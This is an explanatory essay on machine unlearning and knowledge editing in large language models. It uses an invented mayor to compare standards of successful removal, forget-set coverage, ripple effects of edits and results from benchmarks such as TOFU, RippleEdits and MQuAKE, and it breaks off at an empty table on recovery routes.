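# How far removing one concept must spread through its associated concepts

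## What does it mean to remove a concept, and when has removal succeeded?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of text and can then repeat or recombine much of it. People want some of that material removed. A private person may ask a company to erase her data, or a publisher may object to a model that reproduces a novelist's prose. Safety researchers worry about models that can explain how to make a pathogen. Machine unlearning is the field that tries to change a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch.

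Privacy law prompted much of the field's early work. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and computer scientists began to ask what deletion could mean once a model had learned from the data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) sketches the history of the early methods, which aimed for exact deletion. One method, SISA, splits the training data into shards, so that deleting a record means retraining only the part of the model that used it. SISA helps only developers who planned for it before training, and even partial retraining takes too much computation for models with billions or trillions of parameters.

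Deleting a row can remove a person from a database, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model's parameters contain nothing like such a row. What the model has learned about a person is mixed up with what it has learned about her job, her town and her family, so anyone who wants to remove her has to decide how much of this related knowledge to remove too.

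### A mayor to forget

In an invented example, Ilse Corran is the mayor of a seaside town called Wexmouth, and a language model has learned about her from local newspapers and a few websites. Users can find information about her by giving her name, or by asking who the mayor of Wexmouth is, whom the novelist Daniel Orme married, or which mayor used to keep a lighthouse, since she is the only one who did. They can also ask who was behind the ferry affair, a local scandal in which the town hall gave a ferry contract to a friend's firm. Corran asks the model's developer to make the model forget her.

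Researchers commonly write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Ilse Corran, office, mayor of Wexmouth) and (Daniel Orme, wife, Ilse Corran). Many triples together form a knowledge graph, in which people, places and events are nodes and the relations between them are edges. Researchers build the graph from a model's answers and should not expect to find it laid out inside the model. It is still useful because it shows Corran as a node with edges to the town, her husband, the lighthouse and the ferry contract.

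To remove something, a developer needs a forget set of examples, such as questions and answers about Corran or articles that mention her. A retain set holds examples of what should survive. Most methods then adjust the model's parameters to minimize a sum, which Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should LLMs Forget* as a forget loss plus λ times a retain loss, where λ sets how much weight preservation gets. The retain term directly protects only what the developer thought to include in the retain set.

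Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) are two very common methods for the forget term. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimizing log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the unwanted answer. Since log p has no lower limit, the method has no natural stopping point and can damage knowledge that should stay. NPO instead minimizes (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the same answer and β is a constant. At the start, p equals p₀ and the push to lower p is as strong as in gradient ascent. As p falls, the expression flattens out and the push weakens toward zero. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), NPO is more stable than gradient ascent.

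Knowledge editing, a related technique, replaces one fact with another. For example, an editor could make the model name somebody else as mayor of Wexmouth. Unlearning removes a fact without supplying a replacement. Concept erasure removes the whole concept, here everything that makes up "Ilse Corran" for the model, rather than one fact or one article. An editor follows a changed fact forward to its consequences, whereas someone who wants to make a fact unrecoverable has to trace it backward, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes, to the facts from which it could be inferred.

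Any target has a neighborhood of linked facts and concepts. Suppose the target is the single fact that Corran is married to Orme. Supporting facts let a user work out the target. If the model still has the facts that Orme's wife is the mayor of Wexmouth and that the mayor of Wexmouth is Corran, a user can combine them. Dependent facts mention the target or follow from it, such as the fact that Orme wrote his third novel in the house he shares with Corran, and they are incomplete once the target is removed. The rest of the neighborhood consists of nearby concepts that should stay, such as Orme's books, the ferry timetable, the county's other mayors and what a mayor does. These groups overlap. If the developer wants to remove Corran entirely, "Orme's wife is the mayor of Wexmouth" can still lead users to her, but it is also a fact about Orme that his readers may fairly want to keep.

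Removal can therefore fail through leakage, where too little is removed and the target comes back through an indirect question or a hint in the prompt, or through collateral loss, where too much is removed and the model loses knowledge or abilities it should have kept. Bogen and colleagues illustrate both with Spiderman. A developer who removes only the copyrighted pictures of him leaves all the pictures of people in Spiderman costumes. Removing comic books, spiders, red, blue and the humanoid form would probably remove Spiderman, but also a great deal that nobody wanted removed.

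### Four standards of success

Suppose the developer runs one of these methods and reports that Corran is gone. Researchers disagree about what would make the report true, and even about how to classify the methods. *SoK* (2025), a survey, lists gradient ascent and NPO among methods that aim to remove a model's internal knowledge. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classifies both as suppression, because they act on the probability of particular outputs without guaranteeing that the model now resembles one that never saw the data.

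That resemblance is the oldest standard. Let D be the training data and F the part of it to forget. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F. (The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give different models.) Unlearning is approximate if the distance between the two distributions is at most some tolerance τ. Researchers may choose the distance measure and may apply it to the models' behavior instead of their parameters, but the comparison is always with models trained without F. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the phrase "machine unlearning" for unlearning defined by this comparison.

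For Corran, the retraining standard may remove surprisingly little. If F is a newspaper profile of her, a model retrained without the profile can still name the mayor of Wexmouth, because the town's website does, and the standard counts this as a success. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) showed the effect with invented professors. A model retrained without one document still scored 98.3 on facts that other documents shared, against 5.2 on facts found only in the missing one. The standard can also remove more than she might expect. If the profile was the model's only source on the ferry service, the retrained model won't know about the ferry service either, and under this standard that isn't collateral loss. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They give the example of a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning, and say that if its general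 skill at mathematics came from that data, the skill should be removed too.

Widening F to every document that names Corran does not guarantee removal either. Bogen and colleagues describe a person whose records a developer has removed before retraining from scratch. A user enters public details about her, and the model combines them with what it has learned from similar people to produce a correct statement about her health. In Wexmouth, the remaining sources might be interviews in which Orme mentions that his wife runs the town hall. A user who enters "Ilse Corran, Daniel Orme's wife" then learns that she is the mayor and, from reports that never named the mayor, what part she played in the ferry affair.

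An inference-based standard rules that out. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) count a fact as deeply unlearned only when nobody can deduce it from the facts that remain. If the model only stops stating the fact when asked directly, the unlearning is superficial. Under this standard, the source of a fact doesn't matter, so the developer may have to remove something from Orme's interviews even though they are innocent. But the standard covers only a stated target. If the target is Corran's role in the ferry affair, facts about the lighthouse can stay as long as they don't help anyone deduce that role.

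Removing a whole person from a model also means removing the facts that connect them to other things. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) define a concept as an entity together with every triple in which it appears as subject or object. For every possible prompt, the prompt and the model's reply together must not contain any of those triples, unless the prompt already contains that triple. For example, a model that has unlearned Harry Potter may not answer "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort, because the question and answer together would form a forbidden triple.

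Nobody can check every prompt, so Yamashita and colleagues test two cases. In Node Unlearning, the prompt gives the relation and the attribute, as in "The mayor of Wexmouth is ...", and the model must not supply the name. In Edge Unlearning, the prompt gives the name and the relation, as in "Ilse Corran is married to ...", and the model must not supply the attribute.

In one method, the model generates its own forget set. It lists triples about the target, the original model checks them, and training then lowers the probability of the attribute given the name. A second loss lowers the probability of whole descriptive sentences that the original model wrote about the target. The model generates a new list of triples in every round so that training can target facts that survived the previous round.

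The researchers tried this on 30 real people, scoring only items that the original model had answered correctly, so every score began at 100 percent. With Mistral-7B, plain gradient ascent on encyclopedia text reduced both scores for the targets to zero, but it also reduced the scores for other people to 9.3 percent for naming them and 12.4 percent for stating facts about them. Gradient ascent on the self-written forget set also reduced the targets' scores to zero. It was far more selective, but still lowered the scores for other people to 69.8 and 84.0 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores for other people were 49.3 and 70.3 percent, so when one person was removed, the model lost about half of its ability to name the others from a description.

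In a side result, Yamashita and colleagues found that when they used only the triples, with the name first and the attribute after it, Mistral produced just 23.9 percent of the facts about a target but still filled in the target's name 80.1 percent of the time. A developer who had stopped a model from producing "mayor of Wexmouth" when given "Ilse Corran" could well find that it still produces "Ilse Corran" when given "mayor of Wexmouth".

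The node-and-edge standard requires removing every fact one step from Corran, whether or not she objects to it and whether or not a public source supports it. The definition doesn't cover facts two steps away, as its inventors acknowledge. For example, a question about the wife of the author of a particular novel passes through Orme, and neither of the two tests is designed to follow such a chain. At the opposite extreme from this whole-entity view, Xu and colleagues target the link between one question and its answer. They locate it in the model's probabilities at the first word that carries the fact. In the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", that word is "Carrie", and the rest is ordinary English that the model should keep. In the Wexmouth case, "Who is the mayor?" and "Whom did Orme marry?" are separate targets, and someone has to list both.

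Finally, some requests aim to remove an ability rather than facts or a person. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, used to measure whether a model has lost hazardous abilities. Removal succeeds if the model answers fewer of them correctly. If Corran's main worry were that people use the model to write fraudulent letters in her voice, removing her biography would hardly help. A user could paste three of her speeches into the prompt, and a model that had lost every triple about her would still imitate them quite well, because imitating a style is a general ability. The developer would have to weaken that ability or block its use, and the list of facts about Corran would not help them work out how.

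### Privacy, copyright and hazardous knowledge

The retraining standard fits privacy complaints about how data was used. If Corran objects that a company used her data without consent, removing the data and retraining the model may be enough, according to Bogen and colleagues. Later inferences about her may also be acceptable, as long as they rest on data the company processed properly. But retraining is not enough if she objects to what the model tells people.

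In some settings, regulators have leaned toward judging a model by its outputs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works for consistent application of the GDPR. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) counts a model as anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant: that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used". This test is for anonymity and does not set out what an erasure request requires, but a developer who had only matched a retrained model could fail it. It is closer to the inference standard, but uses likelihood instead of logical deduction.

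The scope of the duty is unsettled, and Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still debate whether and how Article 17 applies to trained models. In a 2019 case about search engines, the EU's Court of Justice had Google hide results from searchers in the member states but did not require deletion of the underlying data, which is suppression. Californian regulators treat inferred information as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile. The GDPR also makes exceptions for the public interest, and there is probably a stronger case for keeping a mayor's office and her part in a contract scandal than for keeping her home address. None of the four standards by itself determines which of these facts should stay.

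Copyright law in the United States protects original expression but not ideas or facts, so a complaint from Orme's publisher should cover his sentences and perhaps his characters as he drew them, but not the fact that he wrote a novel about a lighthouse. Researchers who study entity-level removal still often cite copyright as their motive, with Harry Potter as the stock example. If Bogen and colleagues are right about the law, removing every triple about Harry Potter would go too far, because it would delete facts that anyone may state and block parody and criticism that copyright permits.

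Retraining can remove less than a rights holder wants. CommonCanvas, an image model, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, but it still produces recognizable images of Mickey Mouse because people's own holiday photographs include him. The legal test is whether an output is "substantially similar" in its expression, and programmers have no formula for that. A filter on outputs may come closest to what a rights holder wants, but it generally has to recognize the character to block it.

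Removing hazardous knowledge has to mean removing an ability, because a model that had forgotten one paper on toxins but could work out its content would be no safer. The international scientific report prepared for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit held that unlearning can help to remove undesirable capabilities, including assistance with biological and chemical weapons, but Bogen and colleagues doubt that it can do so without unacceptable losses. Formulas for toxic molecules can be derived from a high school chemistry course, and few people would accept a model without high school chemistry. A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. Their doubts seem strongest for knowledge that follows from ordinary science, and weaker for specific items such as the structure of the smallpox virus, which they name as something a developer might remove from the training data.

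Yoon and colleagues would accept most of these aims as legitimate but would not call most of them unlearning. They observe that "Forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his books, quotations from them or discussion of the films, and somebody has to choose. Even when a method follows a knowledge graph, someone must decide how far to follow it, and the training data do not settle that. They argue that retraining, by contrast, has an objective basis in a precisely specified forget set F.

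But somebody has to specify F as well. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request for images of one person should cover family photographs, or pictures in which she appears in the background, and they call the trade-offs "difficult, if not arbitrary". For Corran, somebody would have to decide whether F includes a list of the county's mayors, or a review of Orme's novel that mentions his wife. The retraining standard is precise once F is specified, but it replaces the question of which facts to remove with the question of which documents to remove, and doesn't settle the second. Hardly anyone can retrain a large model for comparison, either. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that for language models the retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference. Yoon and colleagues reply that a stated substitute will do, such as the last version of the model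 saved before it was trained on F.

### When the forget set covers only part of a person

Whichever standard a developer adopts, the method works on a finite list of examples, and the choice of list changes the result. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, found across the literature that reported outcomes depend on how researchers construct the target, what data they retain and which recovery tests they run. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, provide the clearest measurement of how the target's construction affects the outcome. They separate the target set, all the information the model holds about an entity, from the forget set, the information the developer manages to write down.

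No one can list the target set for a real person, so Ma and colleagues used invented people. TOFU, a standard benchmark, contains 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each. If a model learns about an author only from those 20 pairs, the target set is, in effect, known. Ma and colleagues then built a second set without using the known one. They prompted the model to write questions about the author, took its most probable answers, and kept the pairs that the model confirmed on repeated checking, until they had 20. They ran five unlearning methods on each set and tested the results on the true set.

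NPO, combined with ordinary training on a retain set, showed the widest gap. Before unlearning, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave the correct answers about the author to be forgotten an average probability of 0.99. This fell to 0.03 after unlearning with the true set, but only to 0.51 with the constructed set. The benchmark's summary measure is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference from a retrained model, so a higher value means a closer match. It was 0.5253 with the true set and 0.0875 with the constructed set. A second, smaller model gave almost the same pair of numbers.

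Another method trains the model to reply "I don't know". It did barely worse with the poorer forget set, because it had taught the model to refuse rather than to forget. The model's answers shared almost no words with the correct ones, but the correct ones kept a probability of about 0.35 even with the true set, and the model still picked the right answer from a list about half of the time.

Coverage explains much of the gap. Ma and colleagues kept the forget set at 20 pairs and replaced more and more of them with pairs from the true set. Forgetting improved for most methods, and the model's other knowledge held steady. Enlarging the constructed set was a poor substitute. Going from 20 to 40 pairs raised the score on their scale of overlap with the true set from 0.31 to 0.41, but increased the rounds of questioning needed to collect the pairs from about 6 to about 36. The larger sets improved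 forgetting, but they also reduced the model's general usefulness for every method except refusal training, probably because more examples meant more parameter updates.

Another gap in the procedure is that the researchers kept only questions that contained the entity's name. A forget set built that way for Corran would leave out questions that describe her without naming her, such as "which mayor used to keep a lighthouse?"

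Yamashita and colleagues also measured coverage. Their default procedure captured only 38 percent of the target's triples on Mistral-7B, yet the targets' scores still fell to zero. When they prompted the model separately for each type of relation, coverage rose to 88 percent, and scores for naming other people rose from 69.8 to 74.2 percent, and from 49.3 to 66.9 on Llama. This is probably compatible with the earlier finding, because Yamashita and colleagues chose the length of training for each target by its results. Enough training could bring a target's score to zero even with an incomplete forget set, but it also lowered scores for related people. A developer with poor coverage seems to have a choice between leakage and collateral loss. As of April 2026, according to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), most methods for removing entities still assumed that a finished forget set would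 be available.

Using invented authors makes all this measurable but less realistic. Ma and colleagues compared entities that a model had learned in a late round of additional training, as in TOFU, with celebrities from its original training. When the entities had been learned late, three of the five removal methods damaged knowledge of other entities of the same kind markedly more than the rest of the model's knowledge. For the celebrities, the damage was even. Knowledge added late appears to be more fragile, so experiments on invented people may exaggerate how much removal damages related knowledge, and perhaps also how easily knowledge of a real mayor with years of newspaper coverage could be removed.

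## When one fact is changed, which other facts should change with it?

A developer writing a forget set for Ilse Corran has to decide which facts belong in it besides the obvious ones. Researchers who edit models have worked on a version of this problem for several years. If they edit a model to name a different mayor of Wexmouth, its answer to "Who is married to the mayor of Wexmouth?" should change too, but its answer about the town's population should not. Editing is easier to study than removal because replacing a fact usually gives the questions that depend on it new correct answers, and researchers can check whether the model produces them.

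Early evaluations of editing mostly checked that a model gave the new answer to rephrased questions and that the edit left unrelated facts unchanged. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers should also check the facts that follow from the edit. They write an edit as (e, r, o) → (e, r, o*), which replaces the object o in a triple with a new object, o*. The edit's ripple effect is the set of triples that the model would have to add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The size of this set is the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France is a severe edit because the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city would also have to change. Giving someone a new sibling is a much less severe edit because it changes far fewer facts.

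### Six tests of an edit

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark around six tests. Their running example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

Four of the tests cover facts that should change:

- Logical generalization covers facts that follow from the rules of a relation. Being a sibling is symmetric, so the model should now name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas.
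- The first kind of composition combines the edit with a fact about the new object. If someone asks for the professions of Prince's siblings, the answer should now include whatever Nicholas did for a living.
- The second kind of composition starts from a different subject and passes through the edited one. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so a question about the siblings of the label's founder should also lead to Nicholas.
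- Subject aliasing repeats the question under another name for the subject, here Prince Roger Nelson.

The remaining two cover facts that should stay the same. Preservation applies to relations that can have several objects. For example, Prince already had a sister, Tyka Nelson, who should still be his sister after the edit. Relation specificity covers other properties of the subject, such as who Prince's mother is.

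The example of the mother has more than one possible answer. Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand to generate questions for logical generalization, and one rule gives siblings the same mother. If an edit makes Nicholas Prince's brother, and Nicholas has a different mother, the rule makes her Prince's mother too. But Prince's mother could equally become Nicholas's mother, or the two could be half-brothers. The edit is consistent with all three outcomes, so someone has to choose which other facts to change.

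RippleEdits takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database of triples. It has 2,000 edits based on recently changed entries, 1,000 on random facts and 1,000 on facts about popular subjects. There are roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit, all within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

The researchers tested three methods that change a model's weights. MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary gradients into more local updates. ROME makes a small change to one of the layers that seem to store facts, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. Only edits that had worked counted, and only questions for which the model had the necessary background knowledge, so the low scores come from neither failed edits nor plain ignorance. On GPT-2, averaged over the three groups of edits, the percentages of correct answers were:

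| Test | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition starting from another subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

Subject aliasing was the exception, with the methods scoring at least 86.8 percent in every setting. They carried the new answer over to another name for the same person, but mostly not to facts that required a further step. The last row is probably the most worrying for anyone who wants to remove knowledge, because after a single successful edit the model got more than six in ten of these other facts about the subject wrong, though it had known them before.

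Facts about well-known subjects were harder to update consistently. When ROME was used to edit the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8 percent for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts, so each edit has more consequences.

They also tried leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. GPT-3, a much larger model, averaged between 77.7 and 90.3 percent across the three groups. The models could evidently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt. The weight edits had changed an answer without giving the models a fact they could reason with.

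### Longer chains of facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) is a benchmark for this weakness. If an editor makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, a model should also change its answer about whom the prime minister is married to. The questions need two, three or four steps, and the model has to get through all of them to reach the right answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, collected results for GPT-J by number of steps, as percentages of questions answered correctly:

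| Method | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| MEND | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| ROME | 33.8 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| MEMIT | 22.5 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| RippleCoT | 80.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

For ROME and MEMIT, nearly all of the loss occurs between two and three steps. The small recovery at four steps may not mean much, and Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that the field needs more reliable multi-hop evaluations before it can make progress. The scoring is also generous, since Zhao and colleagues phrased each question three ways and counted it as a success if at least one answer was correct.

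A model can score low on a chain because the edit failed, because the edit damaged another fact in the chain, or because the model can recall each fact but not combine them. To distinguish these causes, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores each step of a two-step question separately. It also separates the 240 questions with the edited fact in the first step from the 359 with it in the second.

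RippleCoT, the method in the bottom row, doesn't change the model's weights. The prompt contains the new fact and five worked examples, each with its own new fact, a question, reasoning that splits the question into steps, and an answer. Part of its advantage comes from good examples, which Zhao and colleagues took from MQuAKE itself. When GPT-J wrote the examples instead, with none to copy from, overall accuracy fell from 81.7 to 69.5 percent. On RippleEdits with GPT-J, RippleCoT scored 47.5 percent, slightly below MEMIT's 50.2.

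A developer cannot remove anything this way, because the old fact stays in the weights and returns when the prompt is gone. But the result matters for removal because it shows that even a small model from 2021 can link separate facts quite reliably when it writes out intermediate steps. After a removal, a model could use the same ability to infer the target from the facts that remain.

### Why a change reaches some facts and misses others

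Logic determines which facts ought to follow an edit, but the edit acts on parameters. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, therefore looked at how far two facts depend on the same parameters. Take a fact x with question qₓ and answer aₓ. The gradient of P(aₓ | qₓ) describes how the probability of the answer would respond to a small change in each parameter. GradSim is the cosine of the angle between the gradients of two facts:

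GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

GradSim is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. A simple approximation shows why it might predict ripples. If training moves the parameters a small distance η along the gradient of x, the probability of y's answer changes by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. For gradients of a given size, this change is proportional to GradSim, whether or not x and y are logically connected. Real edits are larger and follow other directions, so the approximation needs testing.

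Qin and colleagues tested GradSim with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, mostly using the popular subjects from RippleEdits. They compared GradSim with several measures of how well the edited model handled related questions, such as the rise in the probability of the new correct answer. The correlation reached 0.85. The data points fell into two clusters, which they think correspond to successful and unsuccessful edits. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the gap between the clusters, and GradSim may be worse at ranking facts within a single cluster.

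Gradient similarity also helps to explain some editing failures. After an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria, the model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation have very similar gradients, so the edit affects both in the same way. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the model may also output "Syria", although the edit implies Arabic. Here the gradient of the edited fact is closer to that of the wrong answer than to that of the right one. When the researchers edited a Chinese-English model in one language and tested it in the other, gradient similarity was close to zero and the edit mostly failed to carry over.

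The paper's abstract attributes all three failures to low similarity, but in the negation result similarity was high and the edit spread to a sentence it should have left alone. A better reading is that parameter overlap doesn't always match logical connection, and an edit goes wrong when connected facts overlap too little or unconnected ones overlap too much.

Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and scores on preservation and relation specificity, the two tests of facts that an edit should leave unchanged. GradSim could help an editor guess whether an edit would produce a wanted update, but not which other facts it would damage.

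### Ripples that nobody wants

Some researchers use "ripple effect" to mean this damage. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a side effect that editing methods should eliminate completely. RippleEdits uses the term for changes that should follow from an edit, such as updating who the mayor's husband is when the mayor changes, so eliminating them would be a failure. Smaller ripple effects may therefore be an improvement or a defect, depending on which definition a paper follows.

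Wang and colleagues found that edits tend to disturb facts with similar internal representations, including facts with no link to the subject in a knowledge graph. Even with the best existing method they tested, 16.51 percent of unrelated facts were severely affected. They reduced the intensity of the effect by 54.75 percent by finding the facts that an edit had disturbed most and training the model on them again, but this works only after the damage has happened.

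*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) presents CLaRE, a method meant to predict the damage beforehand. For each fact, CLaRE runs the model on a prompt such as "The capital of Denmark is" and records the activations at the last token of the subject, "Denmark". It records them at the last layer that earlier work identified as important for recalling facts, usually about a third of the way through the model. It measures the entanglement of two facts as the cosine similarity of their activation vectors. CLaRE needs no gradients, which makes it about 2.7 times as fast as GradSim, and it stores a few kilobytes per fact, while GradSim stores a gradient as large as the model.

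Baser and colleagues applied five editing methods to three models and measured how much 1,000 other facts changed. Rank correlations between entanglement and the size of the change ranged from about 0.70 to 0.92 for CLaRE and from 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. The comparison somewhat disadvantages GradSim, because Qin and colleagues proposed it for predicting wanted updates, whereas Baser and colleagues counted changes in any direction.

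Correlations may also be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers picked pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to raise correlations. The paper's figures for Llama 3 are inconsistent too. CLaRE's correlation with the shift in the model's outputs is 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison, but 0.62 to 0.71 in a layer-by-layer analysis of what should be the same pairs. Even the lower figures are well above GradSim's on that model.

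When the researchers edited one fact in a pair, the other hardly changed if the two had a similarity below about 0.7. Above that, the effects grew sharply but also became more variable. For example, when they changed the capital of Denmark to London in GPT-2 XL, the model's knowledge of Sweden's capital barely changed, although the two facts had a similarity of 0.88. A low score therefore seems to be good evidence that an edit won't affect a fact, but someone should check the facts with high scores to see whether they changed.

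Baser and colleagues then compared 11,427 facts with one another and linked the pairs above the threshold. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had 1,257 links. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9 percent of its links joined facts about different subjects. A developer who includes only Corran's husband, her town and her colleagues in the retain set could therefore easily miss the facts most at risk, which might be about the mayors of towns that have nothing to do with Wexmouth. CLaRE could find candidates for the retain set, but Baser and colleagues have not yet tested whether protecting them reduces the damage.

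### Updating and protecting at the same time

An edit to a model should change the facts that depend on the edited one without corrupting others. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures these two effects separately. The positive ripple rate is the share of facts needing to change that the edit changes correctly. The negative ripple rate is the share of facts needing to stay the same that the edit corrupts. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, the positive rate averaged 62.53 percent, but the negative rate averaged 64.74 percent, which means the edits corrupted most of the facts they should have preserved.

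Huang and colleagues argue that an editor can't fix these problems one at a time, because a single change to the weights produces both. In the layer that the editor changes, each fact has a key, the pattern of activations that retrieves it, and a value, the output that leads to the answer. When two facts have similar keys but need different new values, the weights must change a lot to separate them. When a protected fact has a key similar to that of a fact being edited, some of the change also affects the protected fact. The researchers call these two difficulties pressures.

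Their method plans the values for the edit and all its consequences together, before it touches the weights. It looks for values vᵢ that minimize

L = L(answers) + α Σ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first term is small when the planned values produce the intended answers. The second term penalizes large changes from the current values, where kᵢ is the key of fact i and Wkᵢ is the value that the current weights W give it. This penalty is heavier when dᵢ is high, which happens when the key closely resembles that of a protected fact. The third term discourages plans that pull the values of two changing facts far apart when their keys are similar, since sᵢⱼ is large for such pairs. Before applying a plan, the method checks whether the values still give the right answers, and it rejects the edit if too many do not.

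On Llama 3 8B, accuracy on logical generalization rose from 63.1 percent with the best competing method to 72.1 percent, and relation specificity rose from 58.7 to 72.4. The success rate of the edits themselves fell slightly, from 99.2 to 96.2 percent, mostly because the method rejected 3.7 percent of the requests. When the researchers left out the second term, the two scores for protected facts fell by 16 and 19 points. When they left out the third, the scores for wanted changes each fell by about 11 points. This supports their view that the terms have different effects. The best method so far still misses more than a quarter of the logical consequences.

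The method also needs a list of facts to change and a list of facts to protect before optimization begins. Huang and colleagues generate both lists from logical rules and related facts. An audit of 200 RippleEdits requests found that about 95 percent of the first list and 97 percent of the second were correct. For an edit, logic and the new fact are usually enough to decide which facts belong on each list.

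### What changes when there is no new mayor

Suppose an editor replaces Ilse Corran with an invented successor, Marta Quill, as mayor of Wexmouth. Other facts follow from the new one: Quill's office is now mayor of Wexmouth, the mayor's husband is Quill's husband, and the mayor of the town where Daniel Orme lives is Quill. Questions about these facts each have one right answer, provided the model knows enough about Quill, and the editor can use them in a test.

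This edit also has consequences in the other direction. If the model still contains the fact that Orme's wife is the mayor, either that fact is now false or Orme has married Marta Quill. But most RippleEdits questions test forward consequences, and an editor may accept a leftover contradiction as long as the model answers "Quill" when asked who the mayor is.

Now suppose the developer wants to remove the fact that Corran is the mayor. The facts that Orme's wife is the mayor and that Orme's wife is Ilse Corran together imply it, so the developer has to remove at least one of them as well. Logic doesn't determine which. Removing the first loses something Orme has said in interviews, and removing the second loses the fact that he is married to Corran. If the model also contains the facts that the mayor used to keep a lighthouse and that Corran is the only mayor who did, at least one of those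 has to go too. Several methods exist for choosing which supporting facts to remove, but editing benchmarks don't test the choice.

The parameter measures may carry over more directly. Gradient ascent moves the parameters against the gradient of the target, so by the same approximation as before, facts with a high GradSim should become less likely along with the target. This would help if they were supporting facts, such as Orme's marriage, but do harm if they were facts about the county's other mayors. A developer cannot tell which they are from the similarity score alone.

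Some of the six tests also change meaning. Subject aliasing still applies, since a fact is not gone if the model no longer recalls it for "Ilse Corran" but still does for "Mrs. Orme". How to read relation specificity depends on the target. If the developer is removing only her office, her marriage and her years at the lighthouse should stay unless removing them is necessary to hide the office. If the developer is removing her as a person, those facts should go too, and a high relation specificity score would indicate failure.

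Dependent facts are the hardest cases, because removal supplies no new answer for them. After the edit, the mayor's husband is Quill's husband. After the removal, nobody has replaced Corran, so the mayor's husband is still Daniel Orme. If the model names Orme, a user who knows whom he married can identify the mayor. If the model gives no answer, it has lost a true fact about Orme, and if it names another man, it describes a marriage that doesn't exist.

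Editing scores don't show this difference. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of cases, avoided answering in 45 percent, for instance with "unknown", and gave a wrong name or unrelated text in 34.5 percent. All of these count as errors after an edit. After a removal, the old answer would be leakage, but "unknown" would often be the best answer available.

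A wrong name could be worse than either. Suppose the model retains the fact that the mayor of Wexmouth gave the ferry contract to a friend's firm, but not the fact that Corran is the mayor. If someone asks who was behind the ferry affair, the model may answer with the name of her predecessor, who had nothing to do with it. Granting Corran's request would then have led to a false accusation against someone else. To prevent that, the developer has to decide what the model should say about the affair once Corran's name is gone, and include that answer in the training.

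## Through which associations can a removed entity still be reached?

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget Ilse Corran, and it no longer answers "What is Ilse Corran's office?" Someone who wants to know about her can approach the same information in many other ways. Most of the routes that researchers consider belong to one of these groups:

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
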